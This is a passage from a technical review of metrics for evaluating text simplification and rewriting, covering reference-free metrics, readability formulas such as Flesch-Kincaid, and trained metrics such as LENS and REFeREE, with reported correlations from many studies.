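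The last row shows the fix that Durmus and colleagues proposed. They trained a model to judge faithfulness while also training it to keep a second component from predicting density from the model's internal representation. The correlation with density fell to 0.28, and accuracy in ranking the better systems improved to 59%, which is not far above chance. An otherwise identical model without the second component got 27.7%, so the gain seems to come from removing the information about copying.

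Rewrites raise the same worry, since copying from the original usually preserves the meaning. Lemesle and colleagues ran the equivalent test for paraphrases by checking metrics against edit distance. ParaScore and BERTScore both failed on most of the sets.

### Metrics that favour their own kind of output

Deutsch and colleagues object to reference-free metrics as a class. A translation or summarisation model scores possible outputs for a given input and returns one that scores well. A reference-free metric also scores possible outputs for a given input, so it amounts to a text-generating model. Some output will therefore get the metric's highest possible score, however bad it is.

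They showed that such outputs are easy to find for three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so they ran that model and took its most probable output. COMET-QE is trained to predict human ratings from the source text and the translation, so they generated several candidates with a strong translation system and chose the one with the highest score. QuestEval checks a summary by generating questions and answering them, so they built summaries from article sentences, adding whichever sentence raised the score most at each step.

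In every test, outputs chosen by a metric that uses no reference scored higher on that metric than those of all the competing systems. For German into English, the outputs chosen by COMET-QE scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition. Reference-based metrics rated many of the same outputs as average or worse, and the summaries chosen by QuestEval were among the worst in one collection. One German sentence says that a man is not ill and only has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means tomcat, and a translation that said the man had a powerful cat scored −0.4 on Prism-src, while the correct human translation scored −1.6, where higher is better.

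Human translations also scored lower than the output of ordinary systems that had not been optimized to raise the score. For German-to-English translation, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human reference. The bias against human translations was weaker for COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings that included ratings of human translations.

In the last experiment, Deutsch and colleagues replaced the human reference with the metric's own preferred output and scored every system by its BERTScore similarity to that output. These scores correlated with the systems' Prism-src scores at 0.95 and with their COMET-QE scores at 0.92. A similar test for QuestEval gave 0.88. In practice, the metrics measured how closely each system resembled one particular model, so a system better than that model would lose points for differing from it.

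Similarity to the original is highest for an exact copy, so a high average score means that a system comes close to copying. ParaScore.Free gives its highest score to a text that changes just over 35% of the original in whatever way alters the embeddings least, and nothing in the formula ensures that this text is faithful.

Three replies limit what follows from this. One is that giving every possible output a score for a given input does not by itself bias a metric towards some model. A careful person who rates rewrites against their originals does the same, and we would not conclude that human ratings are biased towards some model. The harm comes from a metric's particular errors, which is why COMET-QE did better than Prism-src.

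Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) had already found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high when their output was close to its own. Deutsch and colleagues respond that the bias exists, but that the earlier study did not find that it harmed the ranking. As evidence that the optimised outputs are poor, they use reference-based metrics, which also have biases, because new human ratings would have cost too much.

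The third reply is that Deutsch and colleagues themselves see no obvious benefit in using a reference to judge how fluent a text is or how faithful it is to its input. Meaning preservation is a form of faithfulness to the input, so even on their view reference-free scores are useful for judging rewrites, though only for diagnosis.

### Do these faults persist?

Newer tests suggest that the original becomes a better yardstick as the metric's model becomes more capable, but they cover translation, summaries, essays and chat, so they are only indirect evidence about rewriting. In *ContrastScore*, Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025) scored translations by the probability that a small LLM assigned to them, given either the source text or a reference. The table shows the average correlation with expert ratings for three language pairs.

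| Model behind the metric | Given the source | Given a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.456 | 0.521 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.466 | 0.531 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.566 | 0.536 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.463 | 0.518 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Using a larger model to score translations hardly improves comparisons with a reference, which require knowing only English or German, but it does improve comparisons with the source, which require knowing both. In rewriting, both texts are in the same language, so a small model may be at less of a disadvantage.

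Using a larger model did not remove the metrics' preference for probable text. Wang and colleagues correlated the probability a model assigned to a text with how far the metric overrated that text compared with people. For summaries, the correlation was 0.348 with the smallest Llama model and 0.381 with the largest. For translations, it rose from 0.212 to 0.352. Some positive correlation is unavoidable because these metrics are computed from probabilities, but it grew with model size instead of shrinking. Longer summaries also got higher scores (a correlation of 0.344 for the largest Llama), while longer translations got lower ones (−0.500). The summary figure does not account for the fact that people may also prefer longer summaries.

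Their remedy scores each token by the absolute difference between the probability a larger model gives it and a tenth of the probability a smaller model gives it. Pairing the 8-billion and 3-billion Llama models reduced but did not remove the preference for probable text, which fell from 0.381 to 0.240 for summaries and from 0.352 to 0.137 for translations. Agreement with people on summaries rose from 0.457 to 0.498.

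Deutsch and colleagues' argument assumes that models have a recognisable style, which also holds for recent LLMs. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), texts by Gemini, GPT and Claude were each more similar to the same model's texts on other topics than to texts by the other two.

The advice to spend money on references looks weaker than it did in 2022. *References Matter* (2025) tested reference-based metrics on two collections of summaries with human ratings. In both, the metrics correlated weakly with the ratings of individual summaries, and the correlations were weaker for summaries by LLMs than for those by older systems. Adding references steadily improved agreement with the ratings for the older systems' summaries, but made no difference or slightly lowered it for the LLM summaries.

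References still help in translation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large LLMs ranked whole systems well, but standard reference-based metrics did better on individual segments.

The effect of a reference depends on the LLM judge. *HoWToBench* (2026) had judges score writing by LLMs with a reference and again without one. With a simple prompt, the rank correlation with people fell from 0.717 to 0.383 for a DeepSeek judge and rose from 0.267 to 0.750 for a Gemini judge. With the paper's own, more structured method, the correlation changed little for either judge. Each correlation is based on a ranking of only nine systems, so a few changes in rank can shift it a lot.

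The most favourable result for reference-free scoring comes from chat about charts. *Lexara-RF* (2026) built a reference-free metric for each of 13 qualities and compared it with a reference-based version. The difference in agreement with people was not significant on 11 of them and averaged 0.04 on the other two. Differences may still exist on those 11, but they are unlikely to be large if the samples were of a reasonable size. On the same answers, BERTScore's agreement with people was 0.46 and BLEU's was 0.18. Few of the 36 cases where the two kinds of metric disagreed most were true errors. In most of them, the user's question allowed more than one good answer and the reference contained only one.

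That result does not hold for every reference-free score. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used entailment scores to check summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 600 summaries from each. The three models' scores overlapped so much that they hardly distinguished the models, and Durmus and colleagues' metrics failed in the same situation. For the 51 summaries with human ratings, the best of three entailment scores had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the overall rating, but with so few summaries the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.53. Agreement was weakest on unsupported claims, such as a benefit that the trial did not show.

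## Do readability formulas show that a rewrite is easier to read?

A lower grade level means that a rewrite has shorter sentences or shorter words, but these are only weakly related to whether people find it easier to read. Unlike the metrics in the previous section, readability formulas use neither the original nor a reference. *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) notes this about the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, the most popular formula.

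### What the formulas count

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level combines two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a text that scores 6 should suit a typical sixth-grader. The table applies the formula to the stroke sentences. The last row is the original with a misplaced full stop: "The drug may reduce. The risk of stroke in some older patients."

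| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| Unfaithful rewrite | 12 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| Faithful rewrite | 12 | 1.50 | 6.8 |
| Original with a misplaced full stop | 6 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The broken version gets the best score of the four. The unfaithful rewrite gets the same grade as the original because "will" and "all" have as many syllables as "may" and "some". The faithful rewrite has three more syllables, and each extra syllable in a 12-word sentence adds almost a full grade. Few readers would find "elderly people" and "medicine" three school years harder than "older patients" and "drug".

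Other formulas measure the difficulty of words differently. The Dale-Chall formula combines sentence length with the share of words that are missing from a list of common ones. The newer version's list has 3,000 words, according to *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of cookie banners in plain language. "May", "will", "some" and "all" are among the most common words in English, so this formula can't tell the original from the unfaithful rewrite either. The SMOG index counts words of three or more syllables:

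SMOG = 3 + √(long words × 30 / sentences)

The formula gives the original a 3 and the faithful rewrite a 10.7, because it counts both "elderly" and "medicine" as long words. Formulas like these work better on passages than on single sentences, where one word can change the score by several grades.

Even on longer texts, the choice of formula can decide which rewrite scores as easier to read. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared biomedical simplifications by two LLMs, Mistral and Qwen, with human ones. The LLM texts scored as easier on Flesch-Kincaid, with grades of 11.81 for Mistral and 11.45 for Qwen against 12.70 for the human texts. On Dale-Chall, the human texts scored as easier by a much wider margin, 9.40 against 12.30 and 12.39. The LLMs apparently wrote shorter sentences or words but used less familiar vocabulary.

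### Lower grades without easier text

According to *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021), Rudolf Flesch based the first version of the formula, in 1943, on reading tests for children in grades 3 to 7. In 1975, Kincaid and colleagues derived the current weights from the results of 531 US Navy personnel, who took a standard reading test and answered questions about 18 passages from training manuals. People wrote all these passages, mostly without errors, so a short sentence in them was nearly always complete.

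Tanprasert and Kauchak then deliberately damaged the output of five simplification systems and recalculated the scores. They chose the places to edit at random, so they averaged the results over 100 runs. The table shows the results of editing every sentence in the output of Dress-Ls, a neural system from 2017.

| Edit to each sentence | Flesch-Kincaid | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
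| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

The last edit made the text much worse but lowered its Flesch-Kincaid grade from fifth to below first. SARI hardly changed, so reporting it alongside Flesch-Kincaid would not have shown the damage. BLEU did fall, but a much smaller edit was enough to change the ranking of the systems. Inserting a full stop into a tenth of the sentences lowered Dress-Ls's grade to 4.54, below the 4.78 of the system that had been ahead of it, while BLEU fell only from 0.237 to 0.233.

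LLMs rarely insert full stops at random, so this experiment doesn't show that the formula fails on fluent prose. But fluent edits can have the same effect. Deleting "in some older patients" from the stroke sentence leaves "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke", which is still fluent. Its grade is 0.8, three grades below the original, but the reader no longer learns who might benefit.

Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend replacing the readability grade with average sentence length, average syllables per word and the share of split sentences, which show how a system changed the text. Hybrid, one of the five systems, shortened sentences from an average of 23.1 words to 12.4, close to the human references' 12.7. It split none of them, so it must have shortened them by deleting words. Hybrid also had a lower grade than Dress-Ls, but the grade alone would not show that Hybrid deleted words.

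### Agreement with readers' ratings

Fluent texts are a fairer test, and Flesch-Kincaid does poorly on them too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze compared formulas with annotators' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how easy 60 summaries of ten scientific papers were to read. Experts wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rest. The researchers also prompted five LLMs to rate the summaries using their own judgment instead of a formula. The table gives Pearson correlations with the annotators' average ratings, with signs set so that a positive value means agreement.

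| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 0.16 |
| Coleman-Liau index | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Weakest LLM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.45 |
| Best LLM (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.56 |

Of the eight formulas tested, only Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, which uses letters per word instead of syllables, exceeded 0.3. Flesch-Kincaid was still the most popular measure in the 18 papers on plain-language summaries that Cachola and colleagues surveyed.

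Sixty summaries are too few for precise comparisons. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid, from 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall and from 0.36 to 0.71 for the best LLM. The LLM figures are also slightly inflated because they come from the best of three prompts, chosen on the same summaries. The LLM's advantage over Flesch-Kincaid is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but its advantage over Dale-Chall is less certain.

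Two examples help explain the weak results. Annotators rated the readability of a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome at 4.05 out of 5 on average, and all five LLMs gave it 4 or 4.5. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9, which is college level, although the summary explains the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease". Formulas count a long technical term against a text even if the next words define it. Abbreviations have the opposite effect and lower the grade. A medical abstract about "GCDC", an acid in the blood of jaundice patients, got a grade of 10.0, but Llama 3.3 70B gave it the lowest possible readability rating. The abstract spells out the abbreviation as "glycochenodeoxycholic acid" but doesn't explain what that is.

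These errors can add up over whole collections. Cachola and colleagues ranked ten collections of scientific summaries by average readability. Flesch-Kincaid ranked abstracts of computer science papers second most readable, after summaries for children, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked them last. The abstracts were written for experts, so the formula's ranking is clearly wrong, whether or not the LLM's other rankings are right.

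Cachola and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the formulas estimate how many years of schooling a text suits, while readers judge whether it gives an adult without expertise an overall understanding of the research. Second, the formulas estimate even school level badly, because syllable counts are a poor measure of the background knowledge a text requires. The researchers recommend dropping Flesch-Kincaid for plain-language summaries, keeping Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, and adding LLM judges.

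Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, examined the reasons people give for their judgments of readability. Three people had chosen a level (elementary, high school or graduate) for each explanation GPT-4 wrote in answer to a "why" question, and had given reasons for their choice. Two of the researchers sorted the reasons for 90 explanations into five types and agreed closely.

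Wording was the most common reason people gave for the level they chose, and readability formulas capture part of it. But people who chose "elementary" often pointed to examples and analogies, and people who chose a higher level often said that students learn the topic in a certain course. Neither reason has much to do with the length of words or sentences.

The same study tested 15 traditional measures and six based on language models on five collections of English texts. The table shows the absolute Kendall correlation between each measure and the level of the texts. Flesch-Kincaid reading ease uses the same two averages as the grade level, but a higher score means an easier text.

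| Score | Science summaries | Literary and factual excerpts | GPT-4 explanations | Human explanations | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid reading ease | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LLM judge, three levels | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| LLM judge, 0 to 100 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

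The LLM judges did better than the traditional measures in all five collections. In four of the five, at least one simple count, such as the number of difficult words or syllables, matched or beat the established formulas. For the GPT-4 explanations, this is partly because people tended to assign longer explanations to a higher level. The science summaries have the level that an expert writer aimed for, and the school texts have the grade of the curriculum they come from, so the levels in these two collections are not readers' ratings.

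A model-based score can still measure the wrong thing. Belem, Glenn and colleagues tested a trained model that scores "readability" in the sense of clarity, coherence and sentence structure. Its correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.17, worse than counting words. The researchers suspect that nearly all the texts were clear and correct, so the model gave them the same score. LLM rewrites are usually clear and correct too. A related model from the same developers, which estimates how much expertise a text requires, had correlations of 0.40 to 0.67.

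The 0-to-100 judge had a similar problem on the school texts, where 81% of its scores were one of three values. It gave worse scores to texts with numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville", while the three-level judge was affected more by scientific terms and equations. Both judges used the same LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, so the prompt affects what an LLM judge measures.

### Comparing two versions of the same text

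Most of these tests compare texts that range from primary school to graduate level. Judging whether a rewrite is easier than its original means comparing two texts that are much closer in difficulty.

Cardon and Doğruöz tested eight formulas and 1,066 text features, such as word variety, number of conjunctions and word frequency in large collections. They used the 600 sentences of Simplicity-DA and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs with human ratings, and calculated every measure both for the rewrite alone and as the difference between the original and the rewrite.

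For sentences, the strongest correlation with the simplicity ratings was 0.199 in size among measures of the rewrite alone, for variety of vocabulary, and 0.215 among measures of the difference between the original and the rewrite, for conjunctions. None of the eight readability formulas was among the ten best measures in either group. Rater noise cannot explain these low values, since averages over 15 raters are fairly reliable. For paragraphs, the best measure was the difference in the number of words, at 0.298.

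The change in a formula's score from the original to the rewrite usually correlated more strongly with the raters' judgments than the rewrite's score alone did. Cardon and Doğruöz take this as a sign that raters were judging the change from the original, as the instructions had asked. Researchers should therefore report this change as well as the rewrite's score.

Cardon and Doğruöz argue that the field has yet to define what it is measuring. Low correlations alone do not prove this, since crude measures of a well-defined quality would also agree poorly. Cardon and Doğruöz also tested each feature separately, and a combination might have done better. But their argument fits the evidence that results depend on what raters are asked, and a better formula would not solve that problem.

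Guidroz and colleagues at Google, who ran the large comprehension experiment, also found that changes in Flesch-Kincaid scores had a limited correlation with people's ratings of how easy texts were to understand. They therefore used a Gemini model to judge readability, adjusting its prompt using human ratings of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts.

A helpful change can raise a text's grade. In Guidroz and colleagues' experiment, simplifying a passage on a drug trial increased the share of correct answers to one question by 28 percentage points. One sentence in the passage grew from 29 words to 42 because the simplified version explained what dopamine metabolites are and what certain enzymes do. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade rose by two or three, depending on how the software counts syllables in abbreviations. Shorter sentences elsewhere offset this in the passage's average sentence length,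 so a grade for the whole passage would show neither effect.

A more direct test measures how people read. For *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers. They read paragraphs from 30 Guardian articles, either in the original or in a version simplified by experienced language teachers. On average, 106 people read each version of each paragraph. The researchers measured how long readers looked at words, how many words they skipped and how often they moved back in the text.

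Simplification made reading faster, by about 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. The researchers correlated the change in each paragraph's readability score with the change in eye movements. They tested 20 scoring methods, including six formulas, two commercial systems that schools use, and LLMs such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most correlations were low, and many were not significant. Newer methods did no better than older ones. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau again did best among the formulas, probably because both closely follow word length.

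The simple word properties of length, frequency and *surprisal* matched or beat the best scoring methods in most tests. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding words, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Surprisal was the best predictor overall. It averaged 5.01 per word in the original paragraphs and 4.77 in the simplified ones.

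Gruteke Klein and colleagues also correlated scores with reading measures across all the texts, without pairing each paragraph with its simplification. Most scoring methods did better this way, especially the formulas. This suggests that formulas partly pick up a text's topic, which doesn't change when a model rewrites it. It also helps explain why LLM judges did well on the mixed collections but poorly here, although ratings and eye movements are different measures of ease. The study used human simplifications of news articles, so it doesn't show how well the scores would do on LLM rewrites.

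Surprisal could also mislead. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) points out, in a review of earlier research, that simplified texts with a very restricted vocabulary can be less predictable to a language model than advanced academic prose, because the model saw few such simplified texts in training.

### The case for the formulas

Readability formulas need no training data and can score millions of texts in minutes. Anyone can calculate a grade by hand, get the same result every time and see which words or sentences raised it. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) searched for studies from 2025 that measured readability and found 337 that used formulas and five that prompted LLMs.

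Some evidence supports this preference. *Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023) uses Flesch-Kincaid to score simplicity because it had the highest correlation with human judgments in a 2021 study by Scialom and colleagues. In the collection of literary and factual excerpts that Belem, Glenn and colleagues used, Flesch-Kincaid reading ease had a moderate correlation of 0.37. Those excerpts are ordinary prose of about 200 words each, close to the kind of writing the formulas were intended for.

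LLM judges do not always rate readability better than formulas do. Grossman and Chen tested ten open models on 14 collections of texts in six languages. With an earlier prompting method, the LLMs beat the best formula on only six collections. The researchers then gave the models the human raters' scale, with its definitions, and averaged the scores a model might give, weighted by their probabilities. This new method beat the earlier one on 13 collections.

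They got the most reliable results by combining the two kinds of score:

combined score = c × (LLM score) + (1 − c) × (formula score)

The combined score is a weighted average of the LLM's rating and the formula's score, each expressed in standard deviations from its average in the collection. The LLM's rating has weight c, which is the LLM's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, divided by 10. The formula's score has weight 1 − c. If the LLM rates a text 1.0 above average with a confidence of 7, and the formula scores it 0.5 below, the combined score is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55. This combination beat the formulas on all 14 collections and the LLMs alone on 11, so the formulas apparently contain some information that the LLMs miss.

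In one of the collections, the task is to pick the simpler of two short simplifications of a sentence, which is close to comparing rewrites. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model on English overall, did poorly on it. It gave both sentences the same score in 13.6% of the pairs, which counted as an error. In many of these pairs, the sentences differed by only a word or two, and Grossman and Chen consider a tie reasonable in such cases.

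Thieffry and Martinc show how much the set-up affects language models' judgments of reading level. They asked five open models to assign English texts and Slovenian schoolbooks to grades or levels. When they left the definitions of the levels out of the prompt, one model's average rank correlation with the true levels fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Letting the models reason before answering improved the results. One labelled example per level also helped, but further examples added little.

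Readability formulas may mislead even on large collections of ordinary prose, where they should work best. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) scored the abstracts of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, from 1987 to 2024. Readability declined steadily by every formula. In ratings by six LLMs, each given three prompts, it was flat or slightly improving, with a clear rise after 2022, when AI writing assistants became available.

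The paper attributes the difference to the LLMs, which give little weight to long words and sentences and rate the fluent style of writing assistants highly. If so, LLM judges will tend to overrate rewrites by LLMs. Alternatively, the abstracts may actually have become easier to follow, which can't be determined without human ratings from both periods. The paper recommends combining formulas and other measures with human judgments rather than relying on a single LLM judge.

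Readability formulas are useful for describing how word and sentence length vary across many texts, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two rewrites, especially if one explains a technical term and the other leaves it out.

### Readers with particular needs

Readability depends on the reader, but a formula gives a text the same score for everyone. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) examines how LLMs answer users who mention a disability before asking a question, out of concern that the models may simplify their answers without being asked. According to the paper, an answer can keep exactly the same Flesch-Kincaid grade while losing all its mathematical notation, formal definitions and technical vocabulary. The grade would not show that a student who needed the definitions was worse off.

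For people with dyslexia, the layout may matter more than the wording. Assistive tools often change the font and spacing or read the text aloud. *Beyond Simplification* (2026) argues that supporting these readers does not require lowering the intellectual content. It warns that fluent LLM simplifications can omit required facts or blur distinctions, and the system it describes protects the most important passages from editing. A readability formula would not measure improvements in spacing, and it could score a rewrite as easier to read because a difficult fact was left out.

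*Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) explains that the EasyRead format combines simple wording with pictures for people with intellectual disabilities, cognitive impairments or limited literacy. An EasyRead text gets the same readability grade with or without the pictures.

Medical organisations recommend a reading level for patient materials, commonly sixth grade or below, so formulas often serve as a pass mark in health care. The faithful stroke sentence, at 6.8, would fail a sixth-grade limit, while the one that promises the benefit to every older patient, at 3.8, would pass. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a study of answers for people with diabetes, used Flesch-Kincaid and SMOG but also asked participants for feedback after each simplified answer.

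There is little direct evidence on children, older people, and people with reading or cognitive impairments. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested only adults, and they say these groups most need studying. Many schools and hospitals use readability formulas to choose texts for them.

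## Can metrics trained on human ratings tell good LLM simplifications from bad ones?

Trained metrics are language models fine-tuned to predict human ratings of rewrites. This approach has produced simplification metrics that separate clumsy rewrites from competent ones better than BERTScore and usually better than SARI. But strong LLMs mostly write competent sentences, and these metrics are poor at identifying which of their sentences contain errors.

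### How LENS works

Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) built LENS, the first metric of this kind for simplification. They took 100 Wikipedia sentences and gathered 24 simplifications of each, from neural systems, older statistical and rule-based programs, human writers, and two deliberately bad baselines (an exact copy and a copy with some words scrambled). Five university students rated the overall quality of each simplification from 0 to 100, which gave 12,000 ratings. As in Simplicity-DA, the researchers converted each rating to the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's average.

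LENS needs the original, the rewrite and at least one reference, and it computes a score in four steps.

1. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, turns each of the three texts into an embedding.
2. The metric compares the rewrite's embedding with the other two, number by number, by multiplying the matching numbers and by taking their differences.
3. A small neural network turns the results into a predicted rating.
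4. If there are several references, LENS repeats this for each one and keeps the highest prediction.

LENS is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predicted rating and the human one. Each training sentence had ten references, and LENS uses only the three that give the highest predictions. Suppose people rated a rewrite 0.5, and the predictions against four references are 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. The error is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.06. The fourth reference might split a sentence that the rewrite left whole. Including it would raise the error to 0.30, penalising the metric because two acceptable simplifications differ. On the main test, choosing references this way raised LENS's agreement with people from 0.241 to 0.331.

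Finally, LENS converts its prediction to a scale from 0 to 100 by taking the percentage of a normal curve that lies below it. A score of 50 therefore means that a rewrite is about as good as the average one in the training data, which includes rewrites by weak programs, and a score of 84 means it is one standard deviation better.

The main test, SimpEval2022, has 60 long sentences from recent Wikipedia text. Two people, GPT-3.5 with two different prompts, and the older systems MUSS and T5-3B simplified each one. Maddela and colleagues compared pairs of simplifications of the same sentence, keeping only pairs that all three raters had put in the same order with a clear difference in rating. They scored each metric with a Kendall-like coefficient, the share of pairs it ordered correctly minus the share it reversed. LENS scored 0.331, compared with 0.149 for SARI and 0.112 for BERTScore. LENS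 therefore ordered about two-thirds of these pairs correctly and reversed the rest.

Raters agreed much less on this test set than on the training data. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, fell from 0.70 to 0.32. Maddela and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-3.5, whose simplifications were nearly as good as the human ones.

### Copies and fluent sentences

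Maddela and colleagues tested how metrics score broken text by dropping a tenth of the words from each original sentence, scrambling some of its words, or inserting a full stop in the middle. LENS ranked the texts correctly, with human simplifications first, exact copies of the originals second and the broken sentences last. SARI ranked the broken sentences above the copies, and BERTScore ranked some of the copies or broken sentences above the human simplifications.

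But LENS still scores exact copies fairly high, because the raters in its training data gave copies an average of 76.8 out of 100, more than they gave 11 of the other 23 systems. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on real systems. It compares small models trained for simplification with the same models given only a prompt. The table shows four results on ASSET, a set of Wikipedia sentences with ten references each. Each metric has a maximum of 100.

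| System | Exact copies | SARI | BERTScore | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, trained | 0% | 36.1 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| BART-base, prompt only | 93% | 21.4 | 90.8 | 60.1 |
| Pegasus-XSum, trained | 29% | 33.8 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| Pegasus-XSum, prompt only | 1% | 28.6 | 12.3 | 65.5 |

With only a prompt, BART-base copied nearly every sentence, and its LENS score rose by 16 points. Pegasus-XSum, a model trained to write one-sentence news summaries, had the highest LENS score in the table, although its BERTScore of 12.3 suggests that its sentences had little in common with the references. The same pattern appeared on medical sentences and on news. The most likely explanation is that fluent sentences received high LENS scores even though their content was wrong.

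In 260 trials, thirteen raters chose the trained model's output 122 times and the prompted model's 82 times, and saw no difference in the rest. Cohen and colleagues had removed the copies beforehand, so the result doesn't show how people would have rated those. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, and larger LLMs seldom copy whole sentences when asked to simplify. The same preference could still favour an LLM that edits too cautiously.

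### SLE and REFeREE

Unlike LENS, SLE needs no reference, and it learned from editors' reading levels, not from ratings of simplifications. Cripwell trained RoBERTa on about 294,000 sentences from Newsela, which has each article at five reading levels. Each sentence starts with the level of its article. Since an easy article can contain a hard sentence, the training labels then move up or down by as much as one level, according to the sentence's Flesch-Kincaid grade. For example, a relatively easy sentence in a level-3 article might get 3.5, where higher means simpler. To measure simplification, SLE scores the rewrite and the original separately and subtracts:

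gain in simplicity = SLE(rewrite) − SLE(original)

On 100 human-written simplifications, this difference correlated at 0.516 with human simplicity ratings, almost as high as LENS (0.531). Cripwell also tested the metrics on roughly the top 30% of Simplicity-DA by fluency and faithfulness. On this subset, LENS reached 0.429 and SLE 0.381, while BERTScore fell to 0.142 and SARI to 0.109. This suggests that BERTScore's high correlation on the full set came mostly from detecting broken or unfaithful sentences.

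SLE has the reverse weakness. Huang and Kochmar (2024) report in *REFeREE* that its correlation with simplicity is only 0.018 on Simplicity-DA without that filter. They point out that SLE was not trained on poor machine output. SLE also scores one text at a time, so it cannot detect a change of meaning.

Huang and Kochmar's own metric, REFeREE, takes the original and the rewrite together as input. They had only 2,400 rated simplifications to train on, the same ones used for LENS, so they began the three-stage training by teaching their model to predict scores that a computer can produce in any quantity.

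1. MUSS and two versions of GPT-3 simplified about 200,000 sentences from the web. The researchers damaged 40% of the results by deleting, scrambling or swapping text. The model learned to predict several automatic scores for each pair, including self-BLEU, Flesch-Kincaid and perplexity.
2. The model learned to predict the same scores plus BLEU, SARI and BERTScore for 1,536 sentences that have references.
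3. The model learned to predict the human ratings.

The table shows their results on SimpEval2022. The last column converts each coefficient into the share of pairs that the metric ordered the same way people did.

| Metric | Compares the rewrite with | Coefficient | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | reference | 0.112 | 56% |
| SARI | original and reference | 0.289 | 64% |
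| SLE | original | 0.295 | 65% |
| LENS | original and reference | 0.331 | 67% |
| REFeREE | original | 0.360 | 68% |

REFeREE, which uses no reference, did slightly better than LENS. SARI's coefficient is nearly twice what Maddela and colleagues reported on the same data, probably because the two teams used different software. This higher coefficient removes much of LENS's lead over SARI.

The first stage of training accounts for most of REFeREE's success. Without the first two stages, the coefficient fell to 0.242, and without the damaged texts it fell to 0.289. The second stage, the only one with references, added nothing. Leaving meaning-preservation scores out of the training made little difference, giving a coefficient of 0.358. Huang and Kochmar attribute this to the simplifications in SimpEval2022, which they say generally keep the meaning. If so, a good result on this test is not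 evidence that a metric can detect a changed meaning.

Flesch-Kincaid has a coefficient of −0.356 on the same test, which Huang and Kochmar count as a failure. But a lower grade means an easier text, so a useful formula would have a negative coefficient if they used the raw grade. They seem to have used it, because the formula also correlates negatively with simplicity on the human-written simplifications, where SLE correlates positively. If so, choosing the version with the lower grade would have matched the raters about as often as REFeREE did. The originals in this test are twice as long as those in the training data, and raters may have preferred the versions that shortened or split them.

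The metrics rank differently on ratings of a single quality. For simplicity on Simplicity-DA, LENS reached 0.732 and REFeREE 0.366. For meaning preservation, BERTScore, which needs no training on ratings, reached 0.727 when computed against the original text, higher than LENS (0.636) and REFeREE (0.622).

### Scoring longer texts

People usually want a whole leaflet or article simplified, but LENS agrees less well with people on texts of more than 200 tokens. *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation* (Maddela and Alva-Manchego, 2025) therefore divides a long text into small groups of related sentences and scores each group.

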